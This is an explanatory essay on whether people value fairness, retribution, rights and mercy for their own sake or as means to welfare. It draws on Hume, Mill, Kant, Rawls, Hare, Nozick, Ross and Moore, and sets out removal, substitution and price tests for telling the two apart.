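# Ultimate and purposive values: whether people value fairness, retribution, rights and mercy for their own sake, and how to model preferences accordingly

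## What it means to value something as a means or for its own sake

Something has purposive value for a person if she values it as a means to something else, and ultimate value if she values it for its own sake. A person who takes a bitter medicine values it for the recovery it brings, and stops taking it once she is well. The same person may value an old friend's company without wanting anything further from it.

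The distinction is harder to apply to moral values. Most people care about fair shares, deserved punishment for wrongdoers, individual rights and mercy. They may care because lives go better in a society that has these things. They may also care about them for their own sake, and would go on caring if the benefits disappeared. The two attitudes are usually hard to tell apart from the outside, because fairness and the rest tend to bring benefits. In unusual circumstances, however, they lead to different choices, so anyone who wants to predict what people will choose, or to respect what they want, needs to know which attitude they hold.

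In exact terms, a value is ultimate for a person if she holds it for its own sake, whether or not it brings about anything else. It is purposive if she holds it as a means to a further end, so that the value lapses when the means no longer serves the end. Take two teachers who both mark exams with the pupils' names covered. One does it because biased marks would send the wrong pupils to university. The other thinks that equal work should get equal marks, and that is the whole of her reason. Now give them a pile of papers whose marks will go into a drawer, unread. The first teacher has no reason left to cover the names. The second has the same reason as before. (A third teacher might hold the value in both ways at once, which is probably the common case.)

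Philosophers also call ultimate value "final", "terminal" or "intrinsic" value, or say that a thing is good "as such" or "in its own right". They call purposive value "instrumental" or, more loosely, "extrinsic" or "derivative" value.

The usual way to find an ultimate value is to keep asking why something is good. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* gives the example of helping people in need. This is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. When asked what is good about pleasure, the person may answer that it just is good, which ends the chain. Different people can end it in different places. Frankena (1973), in *Ethics*, works through Socrates' refusal to escape from prison and finds that his duty to obey the state rests on three more basic principles, one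 of which is that people should keep their promises. Socrates might have stopped there, but Frankena points out that, if pressed, he might also have defended promise-keeping as necessary for the general welfare. Promise-keeping would be an ultimate value for him in the first case and a purposive value in the second.

Some philosophers doubt that a chain of means and ends ever stops at something valued only for its own sake. John Dewey held that what is an end in one context is a means in another, so looking for a timeless list of ends is a mistake. He may be right about the list, but to describe what one person values at one time, we only need to find what that person then values without a further reason.

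### Valuing for its own sake and having value in itself

"Intrinsic value" is the most common alternative name and the most misleading. Korsgaard (1996) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, that the term mixes up two contrasts. One is between ends and means, or final and instrumental goods. The other is between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from some other source. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, reads Korsgaard's first contrast as being about how people value things and the second as being about how things have value.

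Someone can value a thing for its own sake even if it has no value in itself, or treat a thing that has value in itself only as a means. Langton gives the example of a miser who values money for its own sake, although money is good only for what it buys. Her other examples are a child who values a tattered teddy bear in the same way, although it has no value at all, and a schemer who treats a person, who has value in herself, as a mere tool. So finding that people value fairness for its own sake would leave open whether fairness has value in itself.

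People also seem to value some things for their own sake because of how those things relate to the rest of the world. The philosopher Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, whose value has little to do with its own properties, such as its shape or ink. Korsgaard's example, a beautifully enamelled frying pan, is harder to classify. She describes such luxurious instruments as things "valued for their own sakes under the condition of their usefulness". If that attitude is coherent, a cook could value her pan for its own sake and still stop valuing it once it could no longer fry an egg, just as she would if its value to her were purposive. The revised edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* leaves room for this possibility, and also for the opposing view that whatever is valuable for its own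 sake owes that value to its intrinsic properties alone. So if people stop valuing something when it no longer benefits them, the value was probably purposive, but this doesn't prove it.

Langton adds a case that fits neither side of Korsgaard's first contrast. Rudolph values his wedding ring for its connection with his marriage. He doesn't value it for its effects, or for its own sake, since without the marriage it would be a piece of metal. Moral values can work like this too. A murdered man's family may want a long prison sentence to honour him, without any thought of deterring others. Their wish isn't purposive in the strict sense, and it isn't ultimate, because it depends on something else they care about. So a researcher who has ruled out every useful effect of punishment has not shown that people want punishment for its own sake.

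### What people value, how they came to value it, and whether they should

Suppose a woman wants a murderer to suffer for what he did, and someone remarks that punishment deters crime. The remark could describe her aim, which would be to deter others. It could explain the cause of her desire, if she grew up in, or descends from, a group that taught its members to want revenge and did well because revenge deterred attackers. Or it could justify her desire, because punishment saves lives, whatever her own aim. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false, but people often switch between them when they argue about fairness and punishment.

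Harman (1994), in *Explaining Value*, distinguishes two senses of "values" and says he is concerned with values "in the descriptive rather than in the normative sense". Descriptive values are what people do value, and Harman asks why they value it and where their feelings and opinions about duty, rights and justice come from. Normative values are what is worth valuing, or what people ought to do. The woman's aim and its cause are both descriptive matters, and whether she is right is a normative one. Harman also notes that one theory can serve in both roles. Utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most happiness, is normally a theory of what is right. A psychologist can instead treat it as a hypothesis about why people react as they do, which requires a different kind of evidence.

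Harman lists three connections between the questions. First, explaining why something is of value might help to explain why people value it. Second, on some theories of morality the two explanations coincide. If what is right is whatever an impartial spectator would approve of, then explaining the approval may also explain the rightness. Third, certain explanations of why people value a thing may undermine their conviction that it is of value. The woman might learn how she came by her wish for revenge and trust it less as a result. That would be a revision of her values and would not show that she never had them.

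This last point matters because much writing on the subject infers the purpose of a value from its origin. People presumably like sweet things because sugar fed their ancestors. But a child eating a sweet is not after calories, and adults happily drink sodas with an artificial sweetener that contains almost none, so the benefit that produced the taste is no part of what they want. The same shift can happen within a single life. A miser presumably first wanted money for what it would buy, and later came to want it for its own sake.

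Fairness could have the same history. People may care about fair division because groups that cared about it cooperated better, and Hume and Mill both tied justice to its usefulness. Someone who inherited or learned the attitude this way might still hold it with no thought of cooperation, and keep to it where no cooperation is at stake. Fairness would then be an ultimate value for her, despite its useful origin. But some people who keep to it in such cases may only be following a useful rule past the point where it is useful. Whether the value is ultimate therefore depends on how it works in the person now, not on its origin.

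### Welfare, welfarism and consequentialism

The benefit that fairness, punishment, rights and mercy might serve is usually welfare, meaning how well individuals' lives go for them. The words "for them" distinguish what is good for a person from what makes the world better. The older Stanford entry gives the example of John, a villain in good health. His health is good for him, but someone might think the world is worse because he thrives. This thought goes back at least to Kant, who held that an impartial observer could take no delight in the unbroken prosperity of a person without a good will.

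Welfarism, the view that states of affairs or policies should be judged only by their effects on individuals' welfare, rules out that thought. If John's health is good for him and makes nobody else worse off, the welfarist counts it as an improvement.

Consequentialism is a different view, that choices should be judged only by how good their consequences are. It doesn't specify what makes consequences good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* observes that consequentialists disagree about what is good but agree that the right choices are the ones that increase it. Classical utilitarianism combines a claim about the good (only pleasure and the absence of pain) with a claim about the right (produce as much good as possible), and the two are easy to confuse because they so often appear together. Frankena's long list of things that philosophers have held to be good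 for their own sake includes pleasure, knowledge, friendship and the "just distribution of goods and evils". A consequentialist who accepts that last item will work to bring about just distributions even where nobody's life goes better as a result, so she is not a welfarist. A welfarist can also reject consequentialism, for example by ranking states of affairs by welfare alone but refusing to commit murder to reach the higher-ranked one.

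That refusal is an example of a nonconsequentialist judgement, which is a judgement that an act is right or wrong at least partly for reasons other than its consequences.

### A means, a goal or a constraint

A person can hold a value such as respect for rights in three ways. It can be a means, which she drops when it stops serving its end. It can be an ultimate goal, in which case she wants more respect for rights, or fewer violations of them, for its own sake. Or it can be an ultimate constraint, a limit on her own actions that holds even when breaking it would prevent more breaches of the same kind.

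The contrast between the goal and the constraint comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick saw that someone could care about rights the way a utilitarian cares about happiness, by trying to minimize the total number of violations. He rejected this "utilitarianism of rights" and instead treated rights as "side constraints" on action.

David McNaughton and Piers Rawling illustrate the difference with a case in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011). Someone is about to kill two innocent people, and the only way to stop him is to kill a third innocent person. A bystander who treats the right not to be killed as a goal should kill the third person, because that results in one violation instead of two. A bystander who treats the right as a constraint should not, even though the killer will then do wrong twice.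 She may do what she can to stop him, short of killing an innocent person herself. McNaughton and Rawling say the two views disagree because the goal gives everyone the common aim that there be as few killings as possible, while the constraint gives each person a separate aim of not killing anyone.

Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* explains that Nozick's constraint forbids killing but does not require anyone to prevent killings by others. On his view, then, the second bystander does not face a contradiction between a duty not to kill and a duty to protect the innocent. Nozick wanted rights to work this way because people are separate individuals, each with one life, and there is no larger social being who suffers one loss to avoid two. Killing the third person for the sake of the other two would leave that person "open to use" by others, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's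 *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*.

The killing case separates a constraint from a means and a goal, but it cannot separate a means from a goal. Someone who objects to killing only for its effect on welfare will, other things equal, prefer one death to two, and so will someone whose goal is fewer killings. Separating the two requires a violation that harms no one. Suppose a man can read his neighbour's diary without her ever finding out, and nothing he learns will change how he or anyone else behaves.

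| How the person holds the right | Kill one to prevent two killings? | Read the diary? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a means to welfare | Yes | No objection |
| As an ultimate goal | Yes | No, it adds a violation |
| As an ultimate constraint | No | No, it is off limits |

Both cases are needed to distinguish all three people, and the diary case helps only if welfare is defined fairly narrowly. Some writers, especially economists, count everything a person prefers as part of her welfare. The neighbour prefers that nobody read her diary, so by that definition the secret reading makes her worse off, and the person who cares only about welfare must object to it too.

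Constraints also vary in strength. Some people hold them absolutely. Others hold what Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls threshold constraints, which no longer apply once the stakes pass a certain level. A person with such a constraint might refuse to kill one person to save two but agree to kill one to save a million. She still holds a constraint, because someone who only wanted to minimize the number of violations would kill one to save two.

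Many philosophers find constraints of either sort puzzling. Bruns (2021) asks in *The Paradox of Deontology* how it can be rational to refuse to commit one murder that would prevent two, when whatever makes murder wrong also seems to make fewer murders better than more. Bruns thinks the answer lies in the moral standing of persons, though committed consequentialists are unlikely to accept it. But the puzzle is about justification, and people can hold a constraint for its own sake whether or not anyone can defend it.

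Whether a value is ultimate is a separate question from whether it is consequentialist. A woman who wants as few rights violations in the world as possible, for no further reason, holds an ultimate value. Yet she will violate one person's rights to protect those of two others, because she judges every choice by its results. Conversely, a doctor may refuse ever to lie to a patient, even to prevent two lies by a colleague, because she believes that doctors who allow themselves exceptions misjudge when to make them and that patients suffer for it. Her rule looks like a nonconsequentialist constraint, but she holds it as a means of protecting patients.

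## What fairness, retribution, rights and mercy would be for if they served welfare

To check whether people value fairness, retribution, rights or mercy as a means, we first have to say what end each would serve. Fair rules might keep the peace, punishment might prevent crime, rights might give people security, and mercy might turn offenders into better neighbours. Each of the four also has defenders who think it is valuable for its own sake.

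### Fairness

The classic argument that justice exists because it is useful comes from David Hume's *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). By justice Hume mostly meant respect for property and promises. He imagined circumstances in which these would not be useful and asked whether anyone would still care about them. If nature gave everyone all they could want without labour, people would have no reason to divide things into mine and yours, because anyone who lost something could easily get another just as good. If everyone cared about others exactly as much as about himself, nobody would bother to separate his field from his neighbour's. Hume thought that married couples already come close to this. At the other extreme, people in a shipwreck grab whatever will save them, no matter who owns it, and Hume doubted that anyone would blame starving people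 for dividing up bread by force. He concluded that the obligations of justice lapse when justice becomes useless.

This is mainly a claim about where justice came from and why it deserves approval. But Hume also asked whether people might have a basic instinct for justice, like hunger. Such an instinct would make justice an ultimate value, however useful its origin, but he thought people had none. He argued that instinct leads birds of one species to build the same nest everywhere, while people build different houses that all have roofs and windows because people everywhere need them. Like houses, the rules of property vary between countries but agree in outline because the needs are the same, and they fill volumes of law on inheritance and contract. The argument works well for property but less well for fair shares, since the idea that equals should get equal amounts is simple enough for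 a small child.

A person can also want equal shares for the sake of welfare. Hume observed that wherever people depart from equality, the poor lose more satisfaction than the rich gain, so an equal division tends to do more good. But he rejected strict equality because differences in skill and effort would soon upset it, and a government that tried to prevent this would have to watch everyone closely and would leave the whole community poorer. Someone who reasons this way favours equality only as far as it increases welfare.

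John Stuart Mill, in *On the Connexion Between Justice and Utility*, the fifth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, thought most people's judgements follow this pattern. He claimed that everyone regards equality as just except where they think expediency requires inequality. People who believe society needs distinctions of rank see no injustice in unequal wealth, while people who think these distinctions inexpedient also find them unjust. If Mill is right, a person who changes her mind about whether an inequality is useful should also change her mind about whether it is fair. But judgements of fairness could instead shape beliefs about usefulness, because people who already think a hierarchy fair have a motive to believe it is useful.

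Mill also argued from disagreement about what is just, such as whether a workers' co-operative should pay its more talented members more. Some say no, because everyone who does his best deserves the same, and the talented already enjoy admiration. Others say yes, because the talented worker contributes more to the product, and withholding his share would be a kind of robbery. Mill thought that neither side could refute the other by appealing to justice, and that only social utility could settle the matter. He took such cases as evidence that justice isn't an independent standard that the mind simply perceives. This isn't a strong argument about what people value, because someone can hold two ultimate values that conflict, and Mill himself says that people also disagree about what is useful.

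On the rival account, fairness concerns what each person can claim. Timothy Macklem, in *The Price We Pay For Justice*, describes justice in this sense as ensuring that each person gets their due, whether through need or merit. If two people have equal claims and only one of them gets anything, the other has a complaint, even if the outcome is the best one overall. Mill accepted part of this. He agreed that an injustice always wrongs a particular person, whereas nobody in particular can demand our generosity, but he thought that usefulness explains why such claims matter. He also endorsed the dictum of the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one. But this is a rule for adding up happiness, and the total may be highest when one person gets everything.

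The accounts also disagree about who can suffer an injustice. Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. We ought to treat them gently, he said, but we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted. Justice pays only among beings who can make trouble for each other. If fairness rests on claims, their weakness is irrelevant, and we wrong them when we take their things. (A utilitarian who counts their suffering will object too, but only to the harm.)

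Suppose a nurse has one dose of a drug and two equally sick patients, both strangers to her. She can give it to the one whose face she prefers, or spend a minute drawing lots. Nobody will ever know how she chose, and the drug will do the same good either way. If she values fairness only for its effects, she should follow her whim and save the minute. But if she thinks both patients have a claim to an equal chance, she should draw lots, even though this takes a minute and makes nobody better off. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell base a general argument against fairness on welfare losses of this kind.

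### Retribution

John Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, compared the two main views of punishment. On the retributive view, it is fitting that a wrongdoer suffers in proportion to his wrong, and better that he does, whatever the consequences. On the utilitarian view, only the future effects of punishment can justify it.

Rawls credits Bentham with working out the utilitarian view of punishment in detail. On this view, penalties work as incentives. Bentham assumes that would-be offenders can take penalties into account, that penalties should give them a motive to prefer a lesser offence to a graver one, and that punishment is in itself an evil. It follows that worse crimes should carry heavier penalties, since a robber who faces the same sentence for robbery as for murder has little reason to spare the witness. It also follows that every penalty should be as low as it can be while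 still preventing crime. Bentham added that a law for hanging thieves brings with it a second provision, forbidding the judge to hang anyone not duly convicted. Someone who cares only about prevention can therefore arrive at proportionate sentences and protection for the innocent without any notion of desert, so a survey finding that people want the punishment to fit the crime would not show whether they care about desert or only about prevention.

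Immanuel Kant, by contrast, rejected the idea that the good of society alone decides whether the state may punish someone, according to the University of Maryland's *A Kantian View of Punishment*. He proposed instead a law of retribution, under which a wrongdoer brings a similar harm on himself: "if you steal from him, you steal from yourself". The law is for courts, not feuding families, and it does not literally demand an eye for an eye. But it does not allow bargains, and Kant would not let a condemned man escape death by submitting to a useful medical experiment. His remarks on punishment are not all consistent, and some of them give deterrence a role. He was clear about murder, though, and thought that even an island people about to disband should first execute their last murderer.

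Even Mill's account of what people want comes close to saying that they want retribution for its own sake. He thought the wish to see wrongdoers suffer grows out of self-defence and sympathy, not out of any thought of usefulness, and he suspected that most people have a "secret hankering" after an eye for an eye. He treated retribution as a means only when judging which retribution deserves approval. The only moral part of the wish, he said, is the control that social feeling has over it, which leads a just person to resent only the injuries that society has an interest in repressing.

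Suppose an old man committed a murder fifty years ago. He is now paralysed and dying, and nobody will ever hear what happens to him. Someone who values punishment only because it prevents crime has no reason to make him suffer, but a retributivist thinks he deserves it as much as ever. The two views also disagree in more ordinary cases. Suppose the police catch nearly all the thieves of one kind but only one in ten of another. Deterring both kinds equally well requires heavier sentences for the thieves who usually get away, but if sentences should match desert, equally guilty thieves should get equal sentences.

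Some people fit neither description because they hold a hybrid view. Oklahoma State University's *Justice* gives an example in which desert makes punishment permissible and protecting society makes it useful. Someone who thinks this will leave the old man alone. She may still care about desert for its own sake, as a limit on whom the state can punish, and she would show it by refusing to jail an innocent man to calm a riot. So her leniency towards the old man is evidence that she doesn't consider desert a sufficient reason to punish, but not that she values it only as a means.

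### Rights

Mill defined a right as something that society ought to defend a person in possessing. A man has a right to what he can earn in fair competition, because society should not let others stop him from trying. He has no right to £300 a year merely because he happens to earn it, but he does if he owns £10,000 of stock that pays three per cent, because society has undertaken to provide that income. Mill's only reason why society ought to defend such things was general utility. The interest at stake is security, which nobody can do without, since no good is worth much if someone stronger can take it away a moment later. He thought this explains why rights feel absolute. He still allowed exceptions, since he thought it may be a duty to steal medicine to save a life, or to kidnap the only qualified doctor and make him help.

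Mill's answer appeals to everyone's welfare, but another appeals only to the welfare of the person who has the right. On the interest theory of rights, whose best-known defender is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has a right when an interest of hers is important enough to put other people under a duty. A right of this kind can lower total welfare. Suppose that a widow wants to stay in her house and thirty commuters want a road through it. If losing the house would lower her welfare by 50 units and the road would raise each commuter's by 2, building the road would raise total welfare by 10. Her right to stay protects her interest but prevents that gain. Someone who takes her side may therefore still care only about welfare, namely hers. If a researcher found that people uphold a right even when it lowers total welfare, that would rule out Mill's reason but not this one.

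Other philosophers, including Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel, hold that rights express a person's status. On this view, to have a right is to be someone whom others may not treat in certain ways, whether or not the treatment would harm her. Stephen Munzer (1979), in *Persons and Consequences*, reviews a similar, strict view held by the law professor Charles Fried. Fried treated moral norms and rights as constraints, based on a view of people as rational agents who are responsible for their choices. Munzer objected that Fried never shows why respect for persons must take this form. A utilitarian who counts everyone's happiness equally can also claim to respect persons.

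Munzer also pressed Fried about exceptions. Fried thought that the norm against harming the innocent does not apply to something as trivial as a pinch, or to a case where killing one person would save the rest of humanity from torture and death. Munzer found it more natural to say, at least of the extreme case, that the norm still applies but the consequences override it. Someone who reasons like Munzer holds a threshold constraint, which gives way when the stakes are high enough, so a test of whether she values a right for its own sake should keep the stakes small.

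Suppose a patient has refused to let medical students listen to her heart, but her doctor lets them do it while she is under anaesthetic. As with the secretly read diary, the act does no harm and she will never find out, but this time the students learn something. Someone who values the right to refuse only for the sake of welfare, narrowly defined, has no reason to object, whether they care about the patient's welfare or everyone's, but someone who thinks the right expresses the patient's status will say that the doctor wronged her.

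### Mercy

A judge shows mercy, roughly, when she punishes an offender less than she might have. She may do it to promote welfare, since a lighter sentence may give him a chance to reform, may help reconcile him with his victim, and usually saves money. A judge who shortens sentences for these reasons should stop if the released offenders go back to crime. A judge may instead act from compassion, because the offender is suffering and she takes that as a reason to spare him whatever the other consequences.

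Macklem argues that compassion and justice exclude each other, at least in part, because being kind or compassionate means not keeping score. When his mother was in hospital, she said that the nurses had dedicated their lives to kindness. Macklem thinks she could not have said this of nurses who only checked her at set intervals and recorded that she had received what they owed her. Mill had already said something similar about returning good for evil, which he thought people had always regarded as waiving the claims of justice for some other reason, never as doing justice.

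This leads to a puzzle, because mercy seems to be either the same as justice or a kind of injustice. Suppose a judge gives a young thief a light sentence. If his youth means that he deserves no more, the sentence is just and she has shown no mercy. If he deserves more, she has given him less than justice requires, and has apparently acted unjustly.

One reply is that desert sets only a maximum, so a judge who stays below it wrongs nobody. But anyone who believes the guilty must get what they deserve cannot say this. Another reply is that punishment resembles a debt, which a creditor may forgive. That works for a victim who gives up her own claim, but less well for a judge, who would be forgiving a debt owed to someone else. Macklem's position implies that compassion does depart from justice and that doing so is sometimes worthwhile. A strict welfarist does not face this puzzle. If punishment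 is an evil, as Bentham held, then any part of a sentence that does no good is waste, and a judge who removes it is correcting a mistake.

Compassion is hard to classify because it is itself a concern for somebody's welfare. A welfarist also counts a prisoner's suffering, but she would be just as glad to relieve the same amount of suffering in someone else, whereas a compassionate judge is moved by this prisoner in particular. (Strictly, she may value his relief for its own sake, more than mercy as such.) To separate the two motives, suppose that a dying prisoner asks to spend his last weeks at home. He will not reform, his victim's family will not forgive him, care at home costs as much as prison, and his release will distress the victim's family about as much as it comforts him. The welfarist then has no reason left to release him, while the compassionate judge still has one, though she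 may decide that it is not enough.

### Rules that work only if people treat them as binding

These cases all rest on the assumption that a person who values something for its benefits will stop valuing it when the benefits are missing. Rawls and the English philosopher R. M. Hare both explained why she might keep valuing it, and why that might be for the best.

Rawls distinguished the reason for having an institution of punishment, which is its effect on society, from the reason for punishing a particular person under it, which is that person's guilt. In his example, a boy asks his father why J went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father says that it protects good people from bad ones. Rawls thought a legislator, who looks to the future, can reason like a utilitarian,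 while a judge looks to the past and reasons like a retributivist. By reasoning this way, the judge carries out what the legislator wants.

Critics had objected that a utilitarian would hang an innocent man to stop a crime wave, provided that everyone thought him guilty. Rawls asked who would have the authority to do this, and what an institution that gave it to them would be like. He called the institution "telishment". Its officials could frame an innocent man during a wave of similar offences, whenever they thought it best for society. Nobody could easily check them, and citizens would never know whether a convict was really guilty, or whether they might be next. It would deter crime about as well as a shop would sell goods if customers learned the price only after agreeing to buy. So a legislator who cares only about welfare has good reason to want judges who will not consider framing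 anyone. (The reply covers institutions, which people know about. It is less clear that it covers a sheriff who frames one man once and never tells anyone.)

He said much the same about promises. When people make a promise, they give up the option of doing whatever seems best when the time comes, so that others can plan ahead. A man who says he broke his promise because it was best on the whole misunderstands what promising is, though he may plead that keeping it would have been disastrous. This holds even for a promise a son makes to his dying father that nobody else hears. The son is bound because he promised, even though breaking his promise would not damage the practice of promising.

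Hare thought that one person uses both of the kinds of reasoning that Rawls assigned to different offices. His lecture *Moral Conflicts* (1978), whose ideas he developed in the book *Moral Thinking*, distinguished an intuitive and a critical level. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles learned in their upbringing, such as not lying and keeping promises. They need these principles because they are often short of time and tend to "cook" the calculation in their own favour, as when a liar persuades himself that his lie does little harm. Hare compared someone who decided every case from scratch to a driver who had forgotten everything he had learned about driving. At the critical level, people with time and information ask what they could accept from the position of everyone affected, which Hare thought leads to the same answers as utilitarianism. They use this critical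 thinking to settle conflicts between their principles and to decide which principles to teach.

Hare would not call these principles rules of thumb, because people feel guilty when they break them and an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb does not. He imagined smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards about what was in it. He was quite sure that he ought to lie, but he would feel guilty anyway, and he thought he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

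The people Rawls and Hare describe resemble the doctor who will never lie because she thinks exceptions would hurt her patients. As Munzer notes, a rule might be absolute and still be valid because it serves an end such as happiness.

In ordinary life such people are hard to tell from people who hold the same values as ultimate. A judge who follows Rawls and a judge who believes in desert for its own sake both refuse to convict the innocent and sentence in proportion to the offence. If asked why a particular man is in prison, both answer that he is guilty. The teacher of a course on MIT OpenCourseWare asks students whether a system of punishment designed for utility would look any different from a retributive one. Asking the judges about their motives may not help much. Hume noticed that people who are used to blaming injustice often do so without thinking of its bad consequences, and Mill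 agreed that a person whose sense of justice is outraged thinks of the case in front of him and not of society at large. The judges would differ mainly in what they said about the rule itself if they had time to reflect and were convinced that it no longer did any good.

Thomas Nagel, reviewing Hare's *Moral Thinking* in the *London Review of Books*, agreed that it is much better for people to feel an overwhelming revulsion against torture than to consider it case by case. But he found it very implausible that our repugnance at betraying someone who trusts us is just the product of a useful upbringing. The reason not to betray them seems to come from our relationship with them. Hare could answer that a well-trained intuition would feel exactly like this, so the feeling alone does not show which of them is right. *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education* (McDonough, 1992)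 argues that everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed, so people must resort to critical thinking very frequently. If so, the accounts should be easier to tell apart, since people who keep having to weigh their rules against each other will often have to show what they think the rules are for.

The table lists the cases in which the accounts predict different answers, assuming the person thinks about the case itself. Someone who follows her training instead may give the answer in the last column even if she values the rule as a means.

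| Value | End it would serve | Case | If she values it for that end | If she values it for its own sake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | Peace, cooperation and the most good from shared goods | One dose, two equally sick strangers, nobody watching, and drawing lots takes a minute | Gives it to whichever patient she likes | Draws lots |
| Retribution | Less crime | A guilty man is dying and harmless, and nobody will hear of his punishment | Sees no reason to punish | Thinks he should still suffer for it |
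| Rights | Security for everyone, or the interests of the person who has the right | Students listen to the heart of an unconscious patient who had refused, without harm or discovery | Has no objection | Thinks the doctor wronged her |
| Mercy | Reform, reconciliation and saved costs | A dying prisoner's release would reform no one, save nothing and distress others as much as it comforts him | Sees no reason to release him | Sees some reason to release him |

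## How to test whether a value is held as a means

Hume imagined a world of plenty, and separately a shipwreck, to ask whether people would still care about property once it stopped being useful. This is a removal test, in which we take away the benefit that a value is supposed to bring and see whether the person still holds the value. In a substitution test, we instead let the person get the benefit another way and see whether she gives the value up. Both tests work best as steps in a longer procedure.

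### Removing the benefit, replacing it and raising the price

Suppose a father gives his two equally well-off adult daughters the same amount of money every Christmas. The first step is to list the ends that equal gifts might serve. The obvious one is peace between the daughters, but he might also want to avoid having to decide who should get more. A longer list is better, because the tests can rule out only the ends that are on it.

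The next step is to remove the end and hold everything else fixed. Suppose the daughters have fallen out for good over something else, and his gifts can no longer affect how well they get along. He also needs a small reason to stop giving equal amounts, or he may continue out of inertia, so suppose a bank adds 5 per cent to whatever he pays into the elder daughter's account. If he now gives her the larger share, peace was probably his reason for equal gifts, though he might have valued equality for its own sake on condition that it was useful, like Korsgaard's cook with her frying pan. If he still gives equal amounts, peace wasn't his whole reason, but equality may still be a means to some other end.

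The third step is to offer another way to achieve the end. Suppose equal gifts keep the peace, but keeping the amounts secret would work just as well. A father who wants only peace should be willing to keep the amounts secret and take the bonus. People may find this case easier to believe, since they don't have to imagine that equal gifts have lost their usual effect. But the alternative has to provide the whole benefit. If the father suspects that the secret will come out, he will stick to equal gifts for the sake of peace.

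In *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (1994), the psychologist Jonathan Baron describes a study that works as a substitution test. He and his colleagues asked people whether a company should clean up its own waste, which threatened nobody, or spend the same money cleaning up much more dangerous waste left by a defunct company. Anyone who wants waste cleaned up only for safety should choose the more dangerous waste, but people preferred that the company clean up its own. A wish to make companies more careful doesn't obviously explain this, because the company pays the same either way.

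The fourth step is to vary the price of keeping the value, for example by raising the bank's bonus to 20 or 50 per cent. A father who wants only peace will give up as much of the bonus as peace is worth to him, but he should give up none of it once peace is out of reach. This test is therefore most informative when the benefit has already gone. If he will still give up some of the bonus then, he has another reason for equal gifts. The highest price he will pay measures how much he cares about equality, not whether he values it for its own sake. He may value it for its own sake and still give everything to the elder daughter if the bank offers to triple the money. And someone who refuses at any price may only be protecting a means to something he considers priceless, such as a child's life.

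The father should be asked for his reasons last, because if he begins by saying that he wants to keep the peace, he may feel he has to make his later answers match. His reasons can still be useful, because he may mention an end that was missing from the list, and a new case can then remove that end too.

### Kant's island, Ross's promise and Moore's empty world

Philosophers have long used removal tests, usually on themselves. In his *Doctrine of Right* (February 1797, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy*), Kant says that an island people about to disband should first execute their remaining murderers. A disbanded society has no law to uphold and no members to deter, so anyone who wanted the executions for those purposes should no longer want them.

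But execution still has one benefit in Kant's case, because a freed murderer could kill again wherever he settles. An islander who cares only about safety therefore has a reason to vote for it. The islanders could avoid this danger by leaving the murderers behind with enough food for life, but that would itself be a punishment. The paralysed old man who committed a murder fifty years ago is a better test, because he cannot hurt anyone. Even this case doesn't rule out every other motive. A person might want him punished because she would feel like an accomplice if she let him off.

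In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross used a removal test against the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Defenders of that view say we should keep promises because each broken promise weakens people's trust in promises generally. Ross imagined two men dying alone together, one of whom has made a promise to the other. General trust will be unaffected whether or not the promise is kept. Ross thought that the promiser still has a duty to keep it, and that anyone who disagrees has probably not reflected on what a promise is. But keeping the promise may still comfort the other man, and breaking it may hurt him. To remove those effects as well, suppose the other man has lost consciousness, and the promise was to tear up a letter that nobody would ever have found.

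Ross also varied how much good breaking a promise would do. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would do A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do B 1,001 units of good, and all the other effects are equal. Someone who cares only about the total good should break the promise for one extra unit. Ross thought most of us would keep it unless the gain from breaking it were much greater.

Utilitarians reply that the other effects are never equal. Keeping the promise strengthens trust, which adds x units of good, and breaking it weakens trust, which removes y units. The comparison is then between 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y, and keeping the promise may well do more good. Ross answered by increasing the immediate good from breaking the promise to 1,000 + x + y + z units, where z is a small positive amount. After subtracting y for the damage to trust, this leaves 1,000 + x + z, which is z more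 than keeping the promise would produce. Anyone who still keeps it gives up z for the sake of the promise itself. This method is useful because people don't have to believe that the side effects have vanished, only that something outweighs them. It still fails if someone privately thinks that x and y are larger than she has been told.

Ross's evidence was mostly his own reflection. He says he genuinely tried to give up his view of promises and could not, and he expected most people to find the same. He used this to argue about what is right, but as evidence of what people value, it covers only one philosopher.

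G. E. Moore went further and tried to remove everything else at once, using what he called the "method of absolute isolation" in *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). *Intrinsic value* (2026), a course handout, phrases the method as a question: "What value would X have if it existed absolutely alone?" A thing that exists alone has no effects, so the test doesn't require a list of the ends it might serve.

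According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore asked readers of *Principia Ethica* to imagine a beautiful world of mountains, rivers and sunsets with no minds in it, and to say whether it would be better than an ugly one. He answered that it would. But later in the book he thought that beauty on its own had little value and perhaps none, and in *Ethics* (1912) he implied that it had none. Perhaps he first answered as he did because anyone who pictures the beautiful world is enjoying the view, and so hasn't really removed the spectator.

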